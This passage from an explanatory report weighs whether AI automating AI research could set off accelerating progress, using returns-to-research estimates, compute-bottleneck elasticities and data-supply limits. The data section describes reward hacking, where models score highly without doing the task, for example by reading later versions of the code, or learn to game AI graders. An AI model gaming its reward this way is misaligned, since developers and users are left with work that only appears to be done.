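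Efficiency growth is also hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates. The table shows the value of r that each estimate implies if research effort triples every year.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial training (pretraining), small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
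| Pretraining, earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages, newer estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The choice of efficiency estimate alone can therefore change the forecast from a rapid slowdown to an explosion.

Some of the measured progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took published model designs and public datasets from several years and trained small models with every combination. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the compute needed for a given performance 12-fold, while better models reduced it 3.7-fold. If only the model improvements counted, r would fall by about two thirds. The right reduction is smaller because choosing and cleaning data is also research, but part of the data gain came from collecting more of the web, which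 researchers can't repeat indefinitely.

Finally, r is a long-run average from a period when inputs grew fairly steadily. Full automation could multiply research effort many times over in months, and nobody has observed a field where that happened. Jones's equation, taken literally, implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in an afternoon, even though experiments take time. It is reasonable to conclude that r is somewhere around 1, but the evidence is too weak to show whether r is above or below 1.

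### How close the loop was in 2026

AI doesn't yet do all of the research, so a high r isn't enough for acceleration today. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much better AI would have to speed up research for progress to accelerate without any growth in outside inputs. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into a single score. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

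r × (effort gained per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from efficiency) > 1

They set r at 1, because efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. For the last term they use 6.5, taken from the relation between training compute and ECI scores. At that value, efficiency has to improve by about 17 percent to raise the score by one point, assuming that efficiency and extra compute have the same effect on capability.

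With r at 1, a 17 percent gain in efficiency requires 17 percent more research effort, so the loop can sustain itself only if one ECI point raises effort by at least 17 percent. Cunningham and colleagues give this threshold as 15 percent because they use natural logarithms, in which a 17 percent increase is about 0.154 (1/6.5).

They then compare the threshold with reported productivity gains. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them four times as productive. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point added about 9 percent to productivity. In natural logarithms that is 0.087, or 56 percent of the threshold.

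Both calculations are correct, but the conclusion depends on an r of exactly 1. The next table shows how the threshold changes with r.

| r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point | Total gain needed over 16 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 36% | 137-fold |
| 1 | 17% | 12-fold |
| 1.2 | 14% | 8-fold |
| 1.9 | 8% | 3.6-fold |

At the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, a fourfold gain would already be enough. But the true gain in research effort is probably well below fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated it, and the staff's estimate applies to people's work, whereas research also needs experiments. In *Notes*, a series from METR, which evaluates AI systems, Thomas Kwa argues that a gain of more than twofold for Anthropic's researchers is plausible. A twofold gain would be about 4 percent per point.

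An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have added 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is increasing. For example, moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

Their paper also supplies the inputs for another calculation, based on spending. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, the share spent on running AI researchers shows how much they contribute at the margin. Older studies suggest that one more ECI point is equivalent to increasing the number of AI researchers by 0.15 to 0.3 log units. For one point to add 0.154 to research as a whole, AI researchers would have to account for at least half of the budget, or all of it if the low end of the range is right. No company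 publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with the shares spent on people and experiments, though it has been growing quickly. Both calculations therefore put the loop below the threshold, unless r is well above 1.

### A threshold that moves

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models how a growth spurt could begin and end. The model uses a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for how many people each patient infects. Here, the number is the gain in research productivity that each improvement passes on to later AI systems, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Each improvement leads to larger ones later if the number is above 1, and the effects die away if it is below 1.

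If AI does all the research and Jones's equation holds, with efficiency measured on a logarithmic scale, the reproduction number is ψ/(1−φ), which is r. In Burtsev's model, this number changes as AI improves. It may rise at first, because more of AI's contributions pass testing and enter the next system. But each research paradigm (a general approach, such as today's neural networks) has a frontier it can't pass. As AI approaches that frontier, progress gets harder without limit and the reproduction number falls towards zero.

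Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback. He set the pace so that, without feedback, AI would take 24 years to get halfway to the frontier. The third column comes from his formula for the reproduction number.

| Strength of feedback | Years to reach 50% and 80% of the frontier | Where the loop amplifies itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.0 and 96.0 | nowhere |
| 0.5 | 21.4 and 74.1 | nowhere |
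| 3 | 12.9 and 24.7 | from 11% to 30% |
| 6 | 8.4 and 11.1 | up to 67% |
| 15 | 4.5 and 5.0 | up to 87% |

These numbers are illustrations, since nobody has measured the strength of the feedback or the distance to the frontier. But they show that a short phase above the threshold can have lasting effects. At a strength of 3, the loop falls back below 1 less than a third of the way to the frontier, yet AI gets four fifths of the way there about 71 years sooner than it would without feedback. Even if the feedback never reaches the threshold, AI gets that far about 22 years sooner.

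Diminishing returns within one approach don't set a final limit, because a new paradigm can make further progress possible and restart the acceleration. Chip-making is a loose parallel, since engineers kept Moore's law going by replacing each manufacturing technique as it approached its limits. But they had decades to do so, and AI that improves AI might exhaust a paradigm within a few years.

In Burtsev's model, extra money and staff speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, and a loop that has just passed the threshold may look unremarkable for some time. A better test than speed is therefore whether each improvement is becoming more effective at producing the next.

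### Whether progress was accelerating in late 2026

The most striking evidence of acceleration is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which its chief scientist published in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later training. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, which came out in 2022, and the text they were tested on was OpenAI's own code.

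Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Such an acceleration would be surprising if returns to research were diminishing quickly.

But the break may have a more ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that when it solved the problem, it could apply its accumulated research and unused computing power all at once. This fits with OpenAI's president describing a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If so, the average of the slow and fast periods is a better guide to the underlying trend than the fast period alone. Data from other companies would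 help to distinguish between the two explanations. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan points out that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models that had about the same loss, though GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149.

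According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR researchers found that OpenAI's loss departs from its earlier trend, while the ECI, a broader measure, does not. They hypothesize that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

The size of the ECI gains also gives little sign of a strong feedback loop, at least up to early 2026. Epoch AI scores GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.0 and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, at 158.6. That is about 15 points a year, which by Cunningham and colleagues' conversion corresponds to a tenfold yearly increase in training compute and efficiency combined. If compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the combined increase would have been 12- to 15-fold. Growth at those rates is therefore enough to explain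 the rise in scores without an added contribution from AI speeding up its own development.

Epoch AI found that capabilities had accelerated earlier on three of four measures, around the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The speed-up coincided with more reinforcement learning and more inference compute. There was no acceleration on the fourth measure, which allows only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools. The speed-up looks more like the effect of a new technique than of AI doing AI research.

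METR's time horizons show a similar pattern. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the estimate based on newer models was about 3.5 months by early 2026, or tenfold growth a year. In November 2026, METR updated the estimate to about 3.6 months. Growth was therefore much faster than in the early 2020s, but there was no sign that the doubling time was still shrinking, as it would be in hyperbolic growth.

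Forecasters have nevertheless become more confident that the loop will soon strengthen. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a unanimous forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

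Outsiders have little way to check such estimates. METR's evaluators had unusually good access to Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about it.

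If the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, the share of research that AI does will soon stop being the main limit on the loop. Acceleration would then depend mainly on r, which nobody has yet measured while holding the supply of chips fixed.

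## Compute as a scarce input to research

Once AI can do research, a company could multiply its researchers within months, but all of them would need chips to test their ideas. The argument that compute would then hold progress back has four premises. First, researchers can't tell just by thinking which changes will improve a model, so they have to run experiments. Second, experiments use compute. Third, beyond some point, more or better thinking can't make up for a lack of experiments. Fourth, companies can add chips much more slowly than they could add AI researchers, even though Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

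The main disagreement is over how far thinking can replace experiments. A careful researcher can choose more informative experiments, stop failing ones early, or try an idea on a small model first. But if ideas keep getting harder to find, each discovery may still take more experiments than the last.

### How much faster research could go on the same chips

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use about σ percent more compute per worker. The usual formula for combining two such inputs is

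R = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

R is research effort, as in Jones's equation. K is research compute, L is research labour (people and AI systems together), and γ is the weight on compute. K and L both equal 1 today. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which is the form Kremer used for land and people.

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^ρ then shrinks towards zero and R approaches a ceiling of γ^(1/ρ). With equal weights, that ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 32 at σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) and 5.7 at σ = 0.71 (ρ = −0.4). The table shows how many times faster research would go, with equal weights and no duplication of effort.

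| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times today's | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

Researchers at Epoch AI argued for a low ceiling, based on an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Tom Davidson disputes their argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), noting that estimates elsewhere in the economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights, that range gives ceilings from about 2 to 100.

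The ceilings also depend on γ, the weight on compute. If γ is two thirds, which was compute's share of OpenAI's research spending in Ho and Whitfill's estimate, the ceiling falls to 7.6 at σ = 0.83 and to 2.8 at σ = 0.71. If γ is one third, they rise to 243 and 16.

Even a low ceiling would allow fast progress for a while, but progress could not keep accelerating. At 5.7 times today's pace, a company would make more than five years' progress in its first year. When AI labour grows along with efficiency, progress in Jones's equation accelerates only while r multiplied by the elasticity of research effort to labour is above 1. At σ = 1 with equal weights, that elasticity stays at 0.5, so r has to be above 2. At σ = 0.71, the elasticity starts at 0.5 but falls to 0.28 once labour has grown tenfold and 0.14 once it has grown a hundredfold, so the r needed for acceleration rises from 2 to 3.5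 and then to 7.3.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions under which growth can keep accelerating in the long run. If σ is above 1, an r above 1 is enough. If σ is below 1, φ must be above 1, meaning that each discovery makes the next percentage gain easier. They find this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

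### Two estimates from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They collected 27 observations, each for one company in one year between 2014 and 2024, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff over that period, and the question was how strongly companies responded. If they chose the cheapest mix of people and chips, then

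ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/c) + constant

where H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and c is the price of a unit of compute. The slope of the line is σ. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI did no research itself before 2025. Their wage figures came partly from financial statements and partly from job postings and salary websites, and they had to guess which chips each company was using.

They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value researchers can easily replace compute, and there is no ceiling.

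Whitfill and Wu's other version counts experiments instead of raw compute. As a company's best models get bigger, the experiments needed to learn about them may have to get bigger too. They therefore divided research compute by training compute to get the number of experiments a company could run at close to full size. In the regression, this adds training compute as a second explanatory variable. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company also runs more experiments.

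The same purchases can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves and a company buys eight times as much for research, while its staff and wages stay the same. The price has halved once and the quantity has doubled three times, so σ is 3. Now suppose the company's best models have also become eight times as large. A full-size experiment takes eight times the compute at half the price, so it costs four times as much, and the company runs the same number as before. The price of an experiment has quadrupled and the number run hasn't changed, so σ is zero.

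Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The version with raw compute has better data behind it. But if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the result, and the result changed completely.

They report similar results from several checks, but the first estimate varies more than those checks suggest. It drops to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating chip prices. A σ below 1 implies a ceiling, but at 0.89 with equal weights that ceiling would be over 300. The estimates based on experiments range from −0.77 to 0.13.

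### How much compute goes to experiments

Neither version used direct figures for research compute, because companies rarely publish them. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. The ratio comes from press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute in 2024.

Epoch AI examined the same reports and reached a very different conclusion. The $1 billion was a cost that OpenAI had spread over several years, so Epoch AI assumed the company had spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates research from training, so Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion for research and development. It then estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released cost only about $500 million. Most of the rest went to experiments and to work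 such as generating training data and training models that OpenAI never released.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used stock-market filings to show that two Chinese companies, like OpenAI, spent most of their research and development compute budgets on work other than final training runs. Final runs accounted for 22.6 percent of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of actual computation than of spending.

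By this measure, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development as on final runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed a ratio of one third. Their estimates of σ would be wrong if the true ratio changed over time. If it had been nine in every year, every value of K/H would be too low by the same factor, and the slope of the line would be unchanged. But if, for example, experiments took a growing share of compute as chips became cheaper, the true σ in the first version is higher than 2.58. The ratio can change. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 took less compute to train than the earlier GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI had more compute available, but that was in 2025, after Whitfill and Wu's data end.

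Assuming that research compute is always a third of training compute is a bigger problem for the version based on experiments, because it means the number of full-size experiments never changes in the data. The regression also holds training compute constant, so only the number of employees can vary K/H. An estimate near zero then means only that companies didn't hire fewer people as wages rose relative to chip prices. Companies racing to grow might have behaved that way whatever σ was. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research compute to training compute has changed a lot.

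### Cheaper experiments, smaller experiments and other routes

Davidson thinks σ in AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1, but his most important reply to the bottleneck argument hardly depends on σ. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on the same chips. Both inputs in the formula double, so research effort doubles whatever σ is. An r above 1 is then enough for acceleration, as in the simpler model without experiments.

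Critics can answer that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current training runs, such as ones that use 1 percent as much compute. More efficient software improves both the experiments and the largest runs, so it doesn't change how many such experiments fit on the chips. In Whitfill and Wu's equation for experiments, the efficiency gains cancel out.

Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the global supply of compute, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence that σ isn't close to zero, but weaker evidence about what would happen with fixed hardware, because the number of researchers was also rising and the leading companies were raising their research budgets. The money OpenAI spent in 2024 outside its final training runs could have paid for up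 to 900 experiments, each costing 1 percent as much as all those final runs combined.

Companies might also learn what they need from much smaller experiments. If a run a thousandth of the usual size gives the same answer, the same chips can run a thousand times as many experiments. That would raise the pace of research once, but Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To keep easing the bottleneck, AI systems would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

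Davidson's third reply is that companies need only one route to better AI that doesn't depend on large experiments. They could improve the software that organises a finished model's work, or use models to produce better training data. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1 percent. But an easy route may soon stop yielding gains, and producing data with AI also takes compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test from July 2026 in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors continued to find improvements, at about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. The test covered only one task, and models have improved since.

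Davidson also points out that the estimates from other industries describe the effect of adding workers, whereas AI systems doing research might become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. That is slightly above the ceiling of 5.7, so either the guess is too high or the ceiling is too low. Davidson thinks any ceiling below 10 is implausible. But eight guesses are not much evidence, and greater ability makes up for a shortage of compute only if it helps researchers learn more from each experiment.

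Davidson adds that σ tends to be higher over longer periods. When labour suddenly becomes abundant, a factory can't use it well at first, but its owners may later find methods that need fewer machines. He expects fast AI researchers to reorganise their work in days or weeks. But they may need to run experiments to find out which new methods work, and those experiments would take time on the same scarce chips.

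In spring 2025, Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 percent. He defined such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (compute multiplied by its efficiency) in under a year, with no new hardware. By his formula, with a thousand times today's labour, research would already be three times as fast at σ = 1 as at σ = 0.83, though he expects a σ between those values to make little difference early on.

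### Improvements that work only at large scale

Small experiments are a poor substitute for large ones if the best ideas look unimpressive at small scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that the training of language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models and measured the efficiency gains from individual improvements, including the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but combining the improvements in one model gave a factor of only 7.9. Adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

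Much of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues compared models of different sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 8-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one that took more compute to reach. They extrapolated that it would be about 77-fold at the amounts of compute developers used in 2017 and 352-fold at 2023 amounts. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text also became more valuable with scale, adding a factor of 3.7 by 2023. In all, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain, and these two changes made up 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

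If this is right, part of the apparent returns to research came from buying more chips. The Transformer's advantage could rise from 77 to 352 without any new invention. Gains of this kind would stop if the supply of chips were fixed, which is another reason past estimates of r may be too high. Researchers with little compute might also miss the next Transformer, because its advantage would look small in the experiments they could run.

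The size of the effect is uncertain. The largest Transformer in these comparisons had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated far beyond the data. LSTMs might also have performed better at larger sizes with more careful tuning. The study leaves out developments since 2023, including reasoning models.

Even if gains depend on scale, progress could continue on fixed hardware, because a company whose compute stopped growing would still have a great deal of it. With compute fixed at its 2017 level, the Transformer would have brought roughly a 77-fold gain. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which progress does stop. Capability in their example is training compute multiplied by either efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With training compute at 100, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten, but raising it further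 achieves nothing until the company gets more chips.

They also suggest that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scales because companies were scaling up. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many such methods exist.

### Compute and land

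Fixed land slows growth in Kremer's model but never stops it, partly because his output equation has a σ of exactly 1. If he had used 0.71 and kept land's weight at a third, output at any given level of technology could never have exceeded about 16 times its starting level, however many people worked the land.

Growth could still have accelerated, because better technology also raised the yield of the land. Once the land was crowded, 1 percent better technology would have supported 1 percent more people, compared with 3 percent more in Kremer's version. If no effort were duplicated, growth would accelerate for any φ above 0, compared with any φ above −2 in Kremer's version.

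Chips play the role of land in two ways, because AI researchers both run on them and use them for experiments. Growth can accelerate even when σ is low if better software keeps increasing the number of useful experiments a company can run on each chip, much as rising yields let farmers grow more on the same land. If only near-frontier experiments are useful, that number doesn't rise. Acceleration then depends on σ, and a value below 1 would end it in the long run. The comparison with land fits best over months, because over years companies can buy more chips, whereas farmers could do little to increase the world's supply of land.

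### An experiment that could settle the question

Cunningham and colleagues consider the existing evidence on σ inconclusive. Even *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models only the replacement of human labour by AI and leaves bottlenecks in experimental compute to future research.

The most direct test would be for an AI company to give its teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but note that it would be expensive. Using AI researchers instead of people would make it cheaper. An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

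However, doubling an input gives very little information about σ. With equal weights, doubling the labour on the same chips would speed up research by 38 percent at σ = 0.71, 41 percent at σ = 1 and 46 percent at σ = 2. These speedups are too close for a manager to tell apart, and a trial would need a huge number of teams to distinguish them.

A much larger change would distinguish these values of σ, and a company could make one cheaply by taking compute away. Suppose some teams kept all their researchers but had only a hundredth of the usual compute for experiments. By the same formula, they would make 4 percent of their normal progress at σ = 0.71, 10 percent at σ = 1 and 30 percent at σ = 2. The teams would need several months to find methods suited to scarce compute. The company would then have to test their improvements in a full-size training run, since a method that works on small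 models may help large ones much more or much less.

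## Data and feedback from the real world

Even with unlimited chips and researchers, an AI company would need data and feedback for its models to learn from. During pretraining, models learn to predict text, such as web pages, books and code, that people wrote for other purposes. Later, they imitate experts' demonstrations of how to do a task well and learn from feedback on their own attempts.

The stock of human text grows slowly, so companies can run out of new text. They can collect more demonstrations from experts, but each one takes an expert's time and shows only what that expert can do. Feedback takes little human time once someone has built a task and a way to grade it, so its supply can grow with the supply of chips. Automated AI research would therefore speed up much less if it depended on new text or experts than if it depended on feedback.

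### When human text runs out

Researchers at Epoch AI made the best-known forecasts. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, November 2022) predicted that companies would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. The latest revision, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, June 2024), predicted that a single model would train on nearly all the useful public text at some point between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

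Text is measured in tokens, which average about 0.8 of an English word. The web pages that search engines index hold an estimated 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10 to 40 percent of that text is worth using, but models can learn more by training on the same text several times. After both adjustments, the stock is equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens. The largest training datasets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years.

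Demand is growing so fast that doubling the stock of text would make it last less than ten months longer. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that private messages and closed social networks would add about a year and a half, but using them would seriously violate people's privacy. Paying people to write more is not feasible at this scale. Ten million people typing all day would produce 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

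By November 2026, developers had used up nearly all the good public text, according to Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a Chinese trade report. Progress had not slowed, because companies had found other data to train on, as Villalobos and colleagues had thought they probably would.

### Paying experts to teach models

The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. This is now a large industry. One supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024, and in August 2026 investors were discussing valuing another, Mercor, at $20 billion. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms.

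Money doesn't reliably buy good demonstrations. Huxiu describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through so many subcontractors that the final price was 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Workers labelled the first 5 percent carefully and padded out the rest. AI companies now test whether each supplier's data improves a model and permanently drop suppliers whose data doesn't.

Chan and colleagues point out that people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for AI systems that already outperform them. Better management can't remove this limit.

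### How a model makes its own training data

*An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (Barber and Denain, 2026) draws on interviews with people who build tasks for reinforcement learning. Suppose a company wants its model to get better at fixing software. It gives the model a program with a bug, somewhere to run code, and a set of tests that the program fails. The model tries to fix the bug 64 times, in a somewhat different way each time. A grading program runs the tests on every attempt and scores it. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to high scores. The company can also save the best attempts as worked examples for later models. In mathematics, the grader compares the model's answer with a known one, or a computer checks each step of a proof.

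The model learns by comparing attempts, so it learns nothing from a task that it always fails or always solves. If it succeeds 2 percent of the time, it has a 73 percent chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, but at a success rate of 0.1 percent, the chance is only 6 percent. Developers therefore want tasks of varied difficulty, so that the model can start on the harder ones as it masters the easier ones.

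This kind of training can make a model better at the tasks than the people who set them, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became better than any human at chess by playing against itself.

Generated data is much less useful when it isn't checked. In 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, enough to rival the amount of good text on the public web within a year. But models that learn repeatedly from other models' unchecked output can start to produce output that is more uniform and less realistic. A grader adds information about which attempts were right, which the output alone lacks.

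Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to build, and Barber and Denain cite an estimate that developers then spend about $2,400 per task on computing. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on tasks and the simulated software in which models carry them out. That is far less than AI companies spend on chips. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said that maintaining quality while building more tasks was harder than finding experts.

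### Where answers are slow, costly or disputed

Models sometimes get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model may find the fix for a bug by looking at later versions of the program. Such failures matter most on hard tasks, where few attempts are right. Suppose 2 percent of attempts are right, and the grader passes all of those and 5 percent of the wrong ones. Then only 29 percent of the attempts it rewards are right. If half of the attempts were right, the figure would be 95 percent.

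Even in programming, tests can show that code works without showing that it is well designed. Chan and colleagues cite a March 2026 study that found, according to its title, that many AI-written changes would not be accepted into the actual software even though they pass a standard benchmark's tests.

Developers are now extending this training to office work, using copies of spreadsheets, messaging programs and customer databases. A grader can check whether a model filed an expense report correctly, but it can't easily judge whether a reorganisation was wise, because the results may take years to appear, managers may disagree about what counts as success, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Another AI model could grade the work against written criteria, but the first model may then learn to get high scores whether or not its work is good.

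In biology, people may agree on what counts as a cure, but experiments are slow, costly and noisy. In *The RL Environment Land Grab*, a 2026 talk, the investor Brian Zhan argues that models can always game the tasks people build, and that lasting feedback has to come from the real world. Periodic Labs, for instance, uses physical experiments to verify the new materials its AI discovers. Such results are harder to fake, but a laboratory can't produce them as quickly or cheaply as a computer can run software tests. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful that models can get round a data shortage by learning from their own actions, in simulations and in the real world. In biology, this would require simulations accurate enough to replace many experiments.

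### Is algorithmic progress really better data?

Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from more and better training data rather than better algorithms. Millidge compares Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025. The two models have nearly the same design, but Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge attributes this to Qwen3's training data, which was larger and much closer to the tasks people test models on, and included large amounts of generated mathematics and code.

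Millidge admits to having no detailed evidence, and proposes testing this view by training old and new designs on old and new data. Patel and Han ran a test of this kind and found larger gains from data than from model design. Their result supports Millidge's view, but only for pretraining small models. They caution that larger models can learn from lower-quality text, so careful data selection may help those models less. Better designs may also have made very large training runs possible, a benefit the experiment didn't measure.

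In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI concludes that data and scale both matter. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At Ho's best guess of a tenfold gain a year, efficiency would have risen about a million-fold between them, but their designs don't look different enough to explain that. Ho thinks the rest came from better data and from methods that, as Gundlach and colleagues found, work better at larger scale. Capabilities also improved in the year before Ho wrote without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

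Adding AI researchers would directly speed up progress if it came mainly from new algorithms, within the limits set by compute and diminishing returns. If progress came mainly from data, the effect would depend on the kind of data.

AI researchers could probably get better at selecting web text, because they can quickly test each selection by training small models on it. But they would all select from the same web, so Cunningham and colleagues think better selection would give a one-time boost. In Patel and Han's experiment, model improvements alone would have doubled efficiency about every 3.2 years, compared with every 1.5 years when the data improved too.

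If the gains depended on expert demonstrations, the time people take to produce them would slow AI's self-improvement. Millidge sees the need for so many demonstrations as a sign that models still lack a basic ability to learn, and so expects advanced AI to arrive somewhat later.

Checkable tasks are the most promising kind of data for an automated loop. Reinforcement learning uses them up quickly, and *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a technical essay, notes that people can't write thousands more by hand for every field. AI systems might design the tasks and graders instead. Ho thinks better tasks alone might drive a software intelligence explosion, even if compute limited other kinds of progress, but doesn't know how far this could go.

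### Text as a fuel

Tamay Besiroglu, a forecaster at Epoch AI, compared the demand for human text to a "literal gold rush" that uses up a finite resource, according to PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* (2024). AI companies started with a stock of text and are moving to data they can keep producing, which is the reverse of Britain's move from the yearly growth of plants to a stock of coal.

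Generated data spread before the old source of data ran out, just as coal spread before firewood ran out. Both also suited some uses before others. Generated data works well in mathematics and code but less well elsewhere.

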